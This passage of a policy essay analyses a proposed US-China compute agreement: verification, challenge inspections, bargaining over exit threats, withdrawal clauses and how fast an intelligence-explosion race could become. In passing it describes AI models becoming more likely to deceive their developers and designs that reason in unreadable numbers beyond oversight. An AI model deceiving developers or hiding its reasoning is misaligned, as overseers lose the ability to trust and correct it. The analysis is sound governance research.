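Privacy-preserving verification could break this cycle at its start. The idea is to let a computer check secret data and release only the answer. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a version for rival states that works as follows:

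1. While a data centre runs, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix what the data was without revealing it.
2. The operator later takes the original data to a neutral data centre that both states oversee.
3. Computers there compare the data with the commitments, so the operator cannot substitute something harmless.
4. A program checks whether the work broke the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

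The inspecting state can keep parts of its test secret too, so that the operator cannot prepare work that passes the test but defeats its purpose. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated a simpler form, in which organisations run agreed code on each other's private data. But it relies on commercial security features in the chips, and Harack would not count on these to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

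If the stronger version worked, a state could prove more while revealing less, so Daley's cycle is not inevitable. He accepts that such methods can limit what a single check reveals. He still has doubts about what many checks reveal together and about who decides how much uncertainty is acceptable, which no program can settle. His case for the cycle rests on history and reasoning, and he does not measure how strong the cycle would be.

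The method cannot verify a suspected hidden site, because a covert data centre would have produced no commitments to check. But the method could still reduce false alarms. If a government could declare its military data centres without exposing their work, it would have fewer secret but innocent buildings for the other side to find.

### How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft handles suspicion

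Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, the head of the agreement's technical body, and the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a model for the draft, allows ten days for an explanation, but Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long.

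If the explanation fails, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection, which the Council must approve by consensus. The accused must then open the site within 24 hours, and meanwhile officials may watch it and search people and vehicles leaving. Both states must approve the inspectors, who may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the state to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes.

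The consensus rule is a serious weakness because, in a Council of two, the accused state can veto the inspection of its own site. Yet the draft lets a state take Protective Actions on "credible evidence", which the Council reviews only afterwards. These actions are meant as a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, with an exception for emergencies. A frightened government could therefore find it easier to justify an attack than to obtain an inspection.

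"Credible evidence" is also a weak standard if nobody defines it. The State Department used the same words to defend its pursuit of the *Yinhe*. The draft requires an attacking state to name its targets and say publicly what would make it stop, and it allows penalties if the Council finds the action unnecessary or disproportionate. But its articles on disputes and Protective Actions provide no compensation for an innocent state.

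A designer could reverse the inspection rule so that a visit goes ahead unless both Council members object. The annual limit of 20 visits would still prevent constant harassment. The agreement could also bar any attack in response to a suspected site until the accused had refused an inspection or inspectors had found something there.

### A timetable for one suspected site

Suppose satellites find a converted warehouse that draws about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. Based on other evidence, the chance of a covert project there is 49%. The two states follow the draft's deadlines, but neither can veto an inspection, and the site must switch off when the inspectors arrive. Assume one day for calling the inspection and three for carrying it out.

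| Day | What happens | Compute a violator could have used since the query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The accuser sends a private query with the site's location | 0 |
| 1.5 | The accused state has to acknowledge it | 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 5 | The accused state has to explain and supply records | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 | The accuser calls an inspection and officials begin watching the exits | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
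| 7 | Inspectors enter and the site switches off | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10 | Inspectors report, and the accuser apologises and pays if they found nothing | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |

If the warehouse held 10,000 legally owned chips, the three-day shutdown would waste about $500,000 of their working life. The accuser could easily pay that, but it would be harder to compensate for exposing what the site does.

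The records due on day 5 should change the accuser's estimate of the chance that a covert project exists. If 80% of innocent states could supply convincing records and 30% of guilty ones could forge them, convincing records would reduce that chance from 49% to 26%. An inspection would still be worthwhile. If inspectors would find a real project 95% of the time and report a nonexistent one 1% of the time, a clean result would reduce the chance to just under 2%. With the costs assumed in the previous section, that is low enough to close the case.

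A refusal on day 7 is more dangerous. At the earlier refusal rates, it would raise the probability of guilt from 26% to 52% if innocent states often refuse, and to 87% if they rarely do. A 52% probability barely justifies partial penalties, while 87% would pass the 80% threshold for destroying data centres. Nobody knows the true refusal rates, so the accuser should first offer a more limited visit, such as one that measures power use and counts chips without examining what they compute. An innocent state with secrets to protect has more reason than a guilty state to accept such a visit.

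Whether a week is fast enough depends on the agreement's compute limit. Between the query and the shutdown, the violator would have completed about 0.24% of a forbidden run if the limit were 10^27 FLOP, but under the institute's limit of 10^24 FLOP it would have finished one by day 3, before its explanation was due. The accuser could instead ask for the site to switch off on day 1, which a 49% suspicion would justify. If the accused state agreed, it would have had time for only about a third of a run. With 100,000 hidden H100s, however, a violator could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in seven hours. Governments are unlikely to exchange messages that quickly, so a limit this low protects the other side only if inspectors find large hidden sites before they start operating.

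## Bargaining when one side threatens to leave

An agreement can also fail even when both sides agree on the facts. American and Chinese inspectors might agree about every chip and training run while their governments disagree about whether a new technique is safe or whether the deal is still fair. Either government could then threaten to leave. The treaty would set the notice period, but the credibility of the threat would depend on what that government stood to gain by leaving.

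### Three purposes of a threat to leave

A state can threaten to leave in order to deter cheating, win better terms or force a decision on a disputed technology. The threat is believable if the state would do better by leaving than by staying once the other side has refused to give way. The table uses the payoffs from the earlier repeated game: 3 a year when both states comply, 1 in an open race and 0 for complying alone.

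| Purpose | Value of staying if the other side refuses | Value of leaving | Believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deter cheating | 0, because the state would be complying alone | 1 | Yes |
| Win better terms | 3 | 1 | No |
| Stop a disputed technology | 3, less the harm the technology does | 1 | Only if the harm is more than 2 |

Plan A relies on this difference. Its threat is to destroy the other side's new data centres. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he wants the threat to be too damaging for a government to use in an ordinary quarrel, such as one over tariffs.

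Stopping a technology is harder than the table suggests, because the other side could go on using the technique without any limits after a state leaves the agreement. The open race might therefore be worth less than 1. Leaving helps only if it lets the state do something it could not do as a member, such as use the technique itself or attack the other side's project.

A state that wants a larger allowance of chips may also disguise that aim by complaining about cheating, because the complaint makes its threat to leave more believable. An agreement could make this harder by requiring any state that threatens to leave to name the breach or decision it objects to.

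### How a state can bind itself

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up its freedom to back down. If a state visibly cannot accept a term, the other side has to drop the term or lose the deal. A state can bind itself this way through law, domestic politics or reputation.

Congress could pass a law requiring the United States to leave the agreement if China permitted a listed technique. The president could then truthfully tell Beijing that the United States would have no choice. The threat would be less credible if the law let the president waive the requirement, as many American sanctions laws do. Few institutions in China could bind its leaders in this way, so Beijing might have to rely on public promises that would be embarrassing to break.

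An election can have the same effect without anybody making a threat. If a leading presidential candidate promised to end the agreement, the sitting president could ask China for concessions to save it. But China might prefer to wait for the result, because a new president could accept the concessions and still leave. Kokotajlo says the pace of the slowdown should depend partly on whether the next administration would keep to it.

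A reputation for carrying out threats to leave helps a state only if it can return to the agreement. Suppose a state leaves for a year over a disputed term and loses 2, the difference between its payoffs under restraint and in a race. If this persuades its partner to concede an extra 0.25 in every later year, and the state values each year at 90% of the one before, the concessions are worth 0.25 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 2.25 today, slightly more than the loss. A state that left permanently would receive none of these concessions.

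It is dangerous for both sides to bind themselves to a bargaining position. If Congress has required a ban on a technique and Xi has publicly promised never to accept one, the agreement ends even though both governments would have preferred a compromise.

A threat to leave also needs a believable promise to stay if the other side concedes. China would gain little by conceding if it expected a new demand every year. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own AI companies before it approaches China, partly because China would take the talks more seriously if the United States had already made sacrifices at home. Regulating first would give China some of what it might otherwise have had to make concessions to get. He expects China to catch up only a little as a result, because so much of its progress comes from copying American work.

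### How fallbacks decide who gets what

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way in 1950 to predict how two sides will divide the gains from a deal. Suppose that an agreement is worth 100 in total. If it fails, the stronger state can expect 30 and the weaker one 10. If the stronger state gets x, Nash's solution is the x that maximises the product of what each gains over its fallback:

(x − 30)(100 − x − 10)

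The product is largest at x = 60, where each state gains 30 and the product is 900. An equal split would give gains of 20 and 40, and a product of only 800. The stronger state therefore gets 60 and the weaker one 40. In general, each state gets its fallback plus half of whatever is left over, so its share is

50 + (its own fallback − the other's fallback)/2

A destruction clause like Plan A's could change these shares. If it cuts the stronger state's fallback from 30 to 10 and leaves the weaker state's unchanged, the shares become 50 and 50. The stronger state loses 10 to the weaker one even if nobody destroys anything, so it would want something in return for signing.

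The clause could reverse the advantage. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, points out that China might depend less on AI chips than the United States and, if so, could gain by triggering the destruction of everyone's chips. If the clause cut the American fallback from 30 to 5 and the Chinese fallback from 10 to 9, the United States would get 48 and China 52.

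Countries that host data centres for the two powers would also gain bargaining power. Kokotajlo calls building them in Mongolia or Canada a huge concession to the host, which could seize or destroy them. Other members would be in a weaker position under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would deny outsiders any AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A small state that left would therefore have a very poor fallback. The rule would put much less pressure on China, which makes its own chips.

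### Why members would prepare to leave

Each extra point of fallback adds half a point to a state's share, so a state has a reason to strengthen its fallback even if it never intends to leave. Suppose either state can spend 8 to raise its fallback by 20. The amounts in the next table are net of that spending.

| Who spends | Stronger state gets | Weaker state gets | Gain from the deal over both fallbacks |
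|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Only the stronger | 62 | 30 | 40 |
| Only the weaker | 50 | 42 | 40 |
| Both | 52 | 32 | 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states spend and end up 8 worse off than if neither had. The deal is also now worth only 20 more than the two fallbacks, down from 60, so a modest shock could make leaving attractive.

A state in a compute agreement might build chip factories, or power stations and empty halls ready for chips. A clause that covered only data centres full of chips would leave these standing. Many would also have ordinary uses, so the other side could not easily call them preparations for a race. An agreement could at least require each state to declare these facilities, and the parties could count them when setting the balance of permitted compute.

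Nash's formula may give too much weight to a state's fallback. A state that would get 30 by leaving has no reason to walk away from an offer of 50, so the other side could make that offer and ignore the threat. If agreements ended only when a state chose to leave, a fallback would affect the shares only if it was better than the offer. A state with a fallback of 65 would need at least 65 to stay. The formula fits better when an agreement can collapse without either side wanting it to, perhaps because of a crisis over Taiwan. Making such collapses less likely would therefore also reduce the reward for preparing to leave.

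### Which state needs the agreement more

Supporters of Plan A expect the deal to appeal to China because China is behind. Astral Codex Ten argues that an enforced tie would favour the state that is losing the race. Under the plan, everyone would publish their research, so the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but lock in some of its lead in compute. Kokotajlo tentatively thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal. American officials may worry more about losing control of AI, but being ahead makes it easier to believe that things are fine.

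The critique questions whether China expects to lose. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and lists many industries where China leads, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. It leaves open whether the American lead will grow, whether eight months would be enough for dominance, and whether Beijing would notice in time if it were. A rising power would need strong reasons to accept such intrusive inspection.

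Kokotajlo concedes much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that China's leaders probably think time is on their side and do not take loss of control very seriously, and that they are unlikely to want a deal while they hold both views. He expects them to change their minds once they see that the American advantage in compute will last and that superintelligence is only a few years away. He says that if China caught up instead, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

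China's latest five-year plan, which its legislature passed in March 2026, is some evidence of confidence, though a published plan is weak evidence of what leaders privately expect. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed a more assured tone than five years earlier, when Chinese policymakers still talked about catching up. Rebecca Arcesati, writing for the China research institute MERICS, says Beijing is betting heavily on AI but warns that success is not guaranteed.

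The interests of China's leaders may also differ from those of the country as a whole. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the deal could enrich ordinary Chinese citizens while reducing the power of the officials who would have to sign it. Someone replied that losing a race to superintelligence would be worse for those officials, who might lose power altogether or even be killed, but this argument works only if they expect to lose the race.

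The overconfidence that could make both states leave an agreement could also stop them from signing one. Suppose Washington believes it would get 60 from a race and Beijing believes it would get 50. Their minimum demands add up to 110, but the agreement has only 100 to divide. If a race would actually give Washington 30 and Beijing 10, both would be rejecting a deal that could make them much better off.

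Status could have the same effect. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports the view that China might accept equality in AI but never a treaty that made American superiority permanent, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. Its author, Zvi Mowshowitz, agrees that terms acceptable to both would be hard to find, but notes that other agreements looked impossible for the same reason until they were signed. Kokotajlo is willing to adjust the terms to suit either side, which can settle a disagreement about how much each gets but not one in which both insist on being first.

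### Plan A's dispute over continual learning

Bargaining would continue after a deal was signed. In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company gets promising early results in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI system learn new skills on the job from fairly small amounts of data. The technique could be worth a lot of money. But developers in the scenario show that a model is safe by studying it before release, and those tests would offer little assurance if the model could learn dangerous skills afterwards. Any covert project could also copy the technique.

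Under the plan's publication rule, the world learns of the results quickly. Chinese regulators think the technique is fine, while American regulators and outside risk assessors want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, make threats and shout. Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too, and the regulators work out the details.

Kokotajlo accepts that an American threat to destroy compute might not be credible in this case. He suggests that the United States could instead impose tariffs, add export controls or even exclude China from the next Olympics. He expects that the more a technique frightens other countries, the less likely it is that anyone will be able to use it.

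In the bargaining example, if each state gets 50 from the deal and 10 without it, the United States would leave only over a technique that it expected to do it more than 40 units of harm. If it valued avoiding a catastrophe at 1,000, it would tolerate a risk of up to 4%, even if leaving would remove that risk.

A series of small steps is harder to resist. Suppose each new technique lowers the deal's value to the United States by 5. No single step is worth leaving over, but after eight of them the deal is worth only 10, the same as the fallback. The threat to leave becomes believable at the ninth step, when the agreement has already lost most of its value.

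A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined how such a step might look. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, but standard tests do not show it. The American safety institute has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, including some about a floating data centre that harms fish. By the time the institute starts talking to the Indian regulator, European and American companies have probably copied the method.

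A month later, researchers find signs that the technique may be making models more likely to deceive their developers. Another month passes before the institute alerts the president, who must convince other leaders that an ambiguous test score justifies a war. The reader doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress this way by more than a factor of two, and preferred controls on chips and factories. The invented story illustrates a real weakness, which is that presidents can settle one alarming dispute but do not have time for dozens of unclear ones.

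### The objection that Plan A is only half a deal

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects more broadly that Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor each other's compute and could destroy it, but barely explains how they would decide what to permit. Under the plan, governments would ban practices that most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The critique argues that without a procedure for making these decisions, the plan looks like "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It says that states sign agreements so that they do not have to settle every dispute by strength, and gives the World Trade Organization's dispute system as an example.

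The critic also thinks it will be hard to agree on a procedure, since one that suits the United States will tend not to suit China. With only two members, there is nobody to break a tie, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. There is also no reason to expect the most influential states to make the wisest decisions about safety.

Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had made the best choice. He invited the critic to propose something better and said the team would adopt it if it worked. He argued that even without a procedure, open research combined with the ability to destroy compute would be a large improvement on the present.

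The critic answered that the lack of structure could prevent anyone from signing. A leader who signed would exchange a vague danger from AI for a definite one, because a rival could then cripple the country's economy at will. The rival might do so for reasons unrelated to AI, or because its president was unstable. A dangerous advance in AI would also be harder to recognise than a missile launch, which radar can detect.

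Kokotajlo's comparison with the present is reasonable for judging a deal that already exists, but the critic is asking whether states would enter one. The destruction clause makes a procedure more important to that decision, because every failed negotiation becomes more damaging. Friedman similarly argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even if both countries fear uncontrolled AI, a shared interest is not yet a bargain that each has a reason to keep.

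### Arbitration, defaults, suspensions and penalties

Arbitration would give the decision to a panel, perhaps with equal numbers of American and Chinese experts and a few members acceptable to both sides. Neither country has a good record of obeying such bodies. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in favour of Nicaragua, and China rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped hearing cases in 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

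A panel would have a better chance if it answered a narrow technical question, such as whether existing safety tests still work on a model after three months of continual learning. The governments would still decide what to do, but each would find it harder to invent the facts.

A default rule determines what happens if the two governments cannot agree. Suppose a technique is worth 20 to China, and the governments can pay each other and split any gain equally. The result depends on how much the technique would harm the United States.

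| Harm to the United States | Allowed unless both agree to ban it | Banned unless both agree to allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | China uses it and pays nothing | China pays 16 and uses it |
| 30 | The United States pays 25 to stop it | The ban stays and nobody pays |

When payments are easy and both sides agree on the facts, the default changes who pays but not whether China uses the technique. In Plan A's dispute, however, the governments disagree about the facts, so talks may stall and leave the default in place. A temporary ban is the safer default because governments can lift it later, but nobody can really uninvent an algorithm, as Kokotajlo points out. Allowing everything by default would also reward states for developing frightening techniques and then selling a promise to stop, much as North Korea sought payment for access to its tunnel.

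Governments could also agree on defaults before a dispute. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a suggestion by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, that people who disagree about AI should choose certain events in advance, such as unemployment above 25%, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of them happen. Both sides could accept this, since sceptics expect the events never to happen and worriers expect that they will. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would honour it, since people have ignored many supposed red lines in AI. Permission that expired automatically would be harder to ignore than a promise to act, because a government would need the other side's consent to continue.

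A temporary suspension stops companies from using a disputed technique while experts study it. It has to cover companies in every member country, or competitors will copy the published method while its inventor waits. The inventor still loses part of its head start, so governments might use suspensions to harass successful foreign companies. A time limit and a cap on the number of objections each year would reduce that temptation.

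Graduated penalties deal with small steps that are not worth leaving the agreement over. If a technique harms the United States by 5 and is worth 4 to China, a penalty that harms China by 6 is enough to stop it, provided that imposing the penalty does little harm to the United States. Schelling made a similar point about dividing a large threat into smaller ones, which a state can carry out early to show that it is serious. Plan A already describes tradable limits on compute, so the penalty could be a smaller allowance of new chips. But if the technique were worth 20 to China, a penalty of 6 would not deter China from using it. Penalties therefore suit techniques that do limited harm better than ones that might cause a catastrophe.

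An agreement could combine these procedures. When either government objected to a technique, companies everywhere would suspend its use for 60 days while a panel studied the technical question. If the governments still disagreed, the suspension would continue for a year, and if a company broke it, that company's country would lose part of its chip allowance.

To discourage false objections, an agreement could require the objecting state to give up some of its own chips. A state that only pretended to fear a harmless technique worth 20 to China could hope to extract about 10 for dropping its objection. Having to give up chips worth 11 would make that unprofitable, but by the same calculation a state that expected more than 2 in harm would still gain by objecting. The right number of chips depends on what the technique is worth to the other side, which the negotiators would have to estimate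 before anyone had invented it.

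## Writing exit terms that allow for a fast race

If bargaining fails and a government decides to leave, the agreement's exit clause applies. It must specify the grounds on which a state may leave, how much notice it must give, what it must do during the notice period, and what happens to anything it gained as a member. Arms-control treaties usually cover grounds and notice but little else. A compute agreement must cover all four, because data centres built under it could make the race after a withdrawal very short.

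### How states have left arms-control treaties

Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and describe the events. Nobody else has to agree that the events were extraordinary. If a compute agreement used similar wording, a government that wanted to leave over Taiwan would only need to name some grievance about AI.

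| Treaty | Notice required | How it ended | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (North Korea's membership) | 3 months | North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, suspended it on 11 June, and revived it on 10 January 2003 | North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002 | Work on missile interceptor silos in Alaska began two days later |
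| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 6 months | The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019, citing Russian violations, and left on 2 August | The United States tested a missile of a banned type on 18 August |
| New START | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 | The limit of 1,550 deployed warheads on each side lapsed |

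North Korea suspended its first withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it would have taken effect. When it revived the withdrawal a decade later, it argued that it owed only one more day of notice. The other members never settled whether this was valid. By then North Korea had already expelled the inspectors monitoring about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The treaty did not require a departing state to give up such material, so North Korea could make weapons from a stock that inspectors had kept frozen since 1994.

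Russia suspended its participation in New START without giving notice of withdrawal, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. It refused inspections and stopped exchanging data, but said it would keep to the limits on warheads. A state can therefore end verification immediately while remaining a party to the treaty.

In the American cases, the notice periods were short compared with the time needed to build new weapons. The United States placed its first interceptor in a silo in Alaska in July 2004, more than two years after it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The 2019 missile test came sooner after withdrawal because the Pentagon had begun research in 2017, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed. But after one test the United States was still far from deploying a force, and Russia had time to respond.

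### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's exit article

The institute's draft agreement keeps the Non-Proliferation Treaty's grounds for leaving but requires much more of the departing state. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, the same as the Outer Space Treaty and longer than the 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI. It must send abroad or permanently disable every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, along with its advanced chip-making equipment. After it leaves, other states may still sabotage or attack its AI projects if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

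Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond what they could readily find in past treaties. The duties would close the gap that North Korea used, but few states would choose to leave this way, because a government that wants to race has no reason to hand over its chips first. It would more likely stop cooperating, as Russia did, and the other members would have to resort to sanctions or force. The article would still make such a case clearer, because a departing state that kept its chips would be in breach whatever it used them for.

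The draft has a weakness if the United States or China leaves. Both sit on the Executive Council, which must approve where a departing state's chips go, so either could have a say over its own chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives this decision to an international agency. Neither version requires the departing state to explain which extraordinary events made it leave, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

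Compute could also build up under the institute's draft, which lets factories keep making chips as long as inspectors monitor them. Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips to lengthen breakout time, but were not convinced this was worthwhile. They expect inspectors to be able to track chips and check how states use them, but this reasoning holds only while the inspectors are there.

### How short the race could become

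In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit, works out how much faster a race would be if Plan A broke down. He compares the data centres built during the deal to dry tinder piled up near a fire. Under Plan A's figures, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030, making it roughly 100 times larger by 2033. Growth then slows, but compute still increases about another 100-fold by 2040.

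Davidson reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. After n tenfold rises, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 takes

1 year / 5^n

By 2033 there have been two tenfold rises, so the explosion is 25 times faster and takes about 15 days. By 2040 there have been four, so it is 625 times faster and takes about 14 hours. Plan A gives a range for growth after 2033, which puts the 2040 figure between about 5 hours and a day and a half.

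A three-month notice period is about six times as long as the whole race in 2033. If the departing state could use its chips freely from the day it gave notice, it could finish the race before the agreement formally ended. Notice protects the other side only if the departing state's compute is frozen during that period.

Longer notice can make things worse if construction continues. With 12 months' notice in 2033, compute would grow another fivefold before the state left, and the race would shrink from 15 days to under five.

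Banned algorithms would build up along with chips. Governments would ban some of the algorithms published under Plan A as too dangerous to use, and Davidson points out that a state breaking the deal could adopt all the banned ones almost at once. It would then start the race with part of the work already done. The number of companies and countries able to run a fast intelligence explosion would also grow during the 2030s, so the exit terms would have to bind more than two states.

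### How uncertain the fivefold figure is

The fivefold figure is a judgement, and other estimates are lower. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so a tenfold rise speeds it up about 3.2 times. Kokotajlo's own rough guess, given to 80,000 Hours, was that a race taking a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033. If compute grew a hundredfold in between, that works out to about 3.5 times faster for each tenfold rise.

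As in the earlier calculation about covert projects, the next table takes research speed to be proportional to compute raised to the power a. The fivefold figure corresponds to a = 0.7.

| Dependence on compute (a) | Speed-up from ten times the compute | One-year race if it started in 2033 | One-year race if it started in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 days | 53 minutes |
| 0.7 | 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
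| 0.5 | 3.2 | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 4 months | 5 weeks |

The figures for 2040 vary enormously, but the conclusion about notice in 2033 is fairly robust. A three-month notice period is longer than the race if each tenfold rise in compute at least doubles the speed of research.

No value of *a* is reassuring about both withdrawal and cheating. A high value slows a covert project but makes an open race very fast. A low value makes the overhang matter less, but at 0.25 the covert project in the earlier calculation needed only 2.3 years.

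*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the closely related question of whether more thinking by researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Its baseline model suggests that it largely can, but an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier suggests that it hardly can.

If thinking can replace chips, an intelligence explosion could be fast even with the compute available in 2030. If it can't, a shortage of chips might prevent an explosion in 2030, and the overhang would remove that protection. Davidson therefore thinks the overhang does the most harm in a world that would otherwise have been fairly safe. Someone who already puts the chance of extinction at 99% loses little from a faster explosion, but someone who puts it at 10% because they expect a lack of compute to slow things down could lose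 a lot.

Some research also takes time however many chips a state has. In the online discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a reader objected that if an experiment takes a week to give a result, more compute will not speed it up. Fitting a year of progress into a day would mean avoiding nearly all such delays at the first attempt. If 5% of the one-year race consisted of steps that nobody could speed up, those steps would take 18 days. The race would then last about 32 days instead of 15 in 2033, and about 19 days instead of 14 hours in 2040. Both are still well under three months.

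### Freezing compute when a state gives notice

A freeze would begin the day any member gave notice of withdrawal, and would stop every member from adding chips or using existing ones for training or AI research. It has to cover the states that are staying because they could otherwise use the notice period to get ahead, and a departing state that foresaw this would give no notice.

Switching everything off would be the easiest freeze to check but would also cut off ordinary customers. Scher and colleagues describe a less disruptive method that might solve part of the problem. With the algorithms of 2025, training an AI system requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could replace the fast cables with slow ones, so a state would have to rewire its data centres before it could train a new system. However, slow cables would not stop existing AI systems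 from doing research, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to monitor than training.

The freeze also has to begin if a state skips the notice. A compute agreement could treat any member that expels inspectors or stops sending data as having given notice that day. Under this rule, the freeze would have begun when North Korea expelled its inspectors in December 2002, and when Russia suspended New START in 2023.

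The procedures for handling ordinary suspicions would be too slow to enforce a freeze. Under the timetable given earlier for suspected sites, inspectors enter on day 7, when a race in 2033 would be nearly half over. In 2040, a state could finish the race in less than the 36 hours allowed for acknowledging a query. Inspectors would already need to be inside the large data centres, with equipment that reports a breach within hours.

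Even a perfect freeze ends when the notice period ends. A state that gave three months' notice in 2033 could start racing on day 91 and finish around day 106. Its rival would have had time to prepare and could start on the same day, so neither would gain from surprise. But both would be running a two-week intelligence explosion, which is far more dangerous than the year-long one they signed the agreement to avoid.

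### Returning each side to its earlier stock

To slow the race again, the states would have to give up the chips they had gained since signing. Plan A tries to do this by destroying new data centres. A state could also hand over or dismantle its chips during the notice period, as the institute's draft requires, but that draft would leave the state with almost no chips rather than its earlier stock.

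Removing even most of the chips is less useful than it sounds. The table starts from the 2033 stock and uses the fivefold figure.

| Share of the 2033 stock removed | Compute left, compared with 2030 | Length of the race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 times | 15 days |
| 50% | 50 times | 24 days |
| 90% | 10 times | 73 days |
| 97% | 3 times | 5 to 6 months |
| 99% | The same | 1 year |

If a state dismantled its chips at a steady rate over 12 months, it would still have half of them after six months and could finish a race in 24 days. The exit terms should therefore require it to switch off all the surplus chips on the first day, but could let it take longer to remove them.

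The chip factories matter as much as the chips. At Plan A's 2033 rate of compute growth, the world's factories would need about two days to make as many chips as existed in 2030, and about three weeks to make nine times as many. An exit clause that removed the chips but left the factories running would therefore delay the fast race by only weeks. This is why the institute's draft covers chip-making equipment.

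Returning to earlier stocks would also affect the two countries very differently. According to the figures Davidson takes from Plan A, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%. Before the deal, the shares were 80% and 8%. Undoing the growth would therefore raise the American advantage over China from less than two to one to ten to one. That gives China a strong reason to stay in the agreement, but also a reason to object to the clause before signing. Davidson notes, however, that China would keep the algorithms that everyone had published, and probably much better chip technology than it had before.

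Nuclear exporters have considered a similar rule. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged them to reserve the right to take back material and equipment from any state that left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taking back a reactor from an unwilling government would be very difficult, and taking back a data centre on its territory would be no easier.

### Limiting hardware while software advances

Davidson would instead prevent the overhang from forming. Plan A holds back software and lets compute grow, whereas he would begin by banning new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the deal then collapsed, a state that wanted more compute would have to build it, which takes much longer than switching on existing data centres.

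The states would still be closer to superintelligence than when they signed, because their software would have improved. But the remaining race would be as short as Plan A's in 2033 only if better software had already covered all but the last 15 days of a year-long race. Governments would also have watched most of that progress happen slowly, with time to stop if it went wrong.

Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative when 80,000 Hours asked him about it, but his main objection was that "you can't really uninvent algorithms". A government can dismantle a data centre, but once people know a better training method, AI systems will stay at least that capable, and it becomes harder to stop them from improving themselves.

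He also thinks that progress through compute is safer while it lasts, because larger versions of familiar systems carry only slightly more risk, whereas the methods that kept them under control may not work on a new kind of system. Davidson agrees that this is a serious drawback of his proposal. Today's models do much of their reasoning in words that people can read. More efficient designs might reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read, and a ban on new hardware would make those designs more attractive. Extra compute would let developers keep a safe method even if it needed ten times as many chips.

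Covert projects could also copy the new software. To prevent this, Davidson suggests better security and algorithms that work only at large scale or on the particular chips that legal projects use. He admits that these measures would solve only part of the problem.

Davidson argues for starting with a hardware limit because governments could reverse it later. If software progress began to look unsafe, they could lift the ban and build more data centres, although this would take a while. If they started with Plan A and then found that they could not verify compliance quickly, they would have to destroy data centres and factories on which their economies depended, and few would agree to that. This is a good argument about hardware, but Kokotajlo's objection applies to the software developed in the meantime, because lifting the ban would not remove a dangerous algorithm that people already knew.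 Both proposals therefore involve something hard to undo, for political reasons under Plan A and physical ones under Davidson's.

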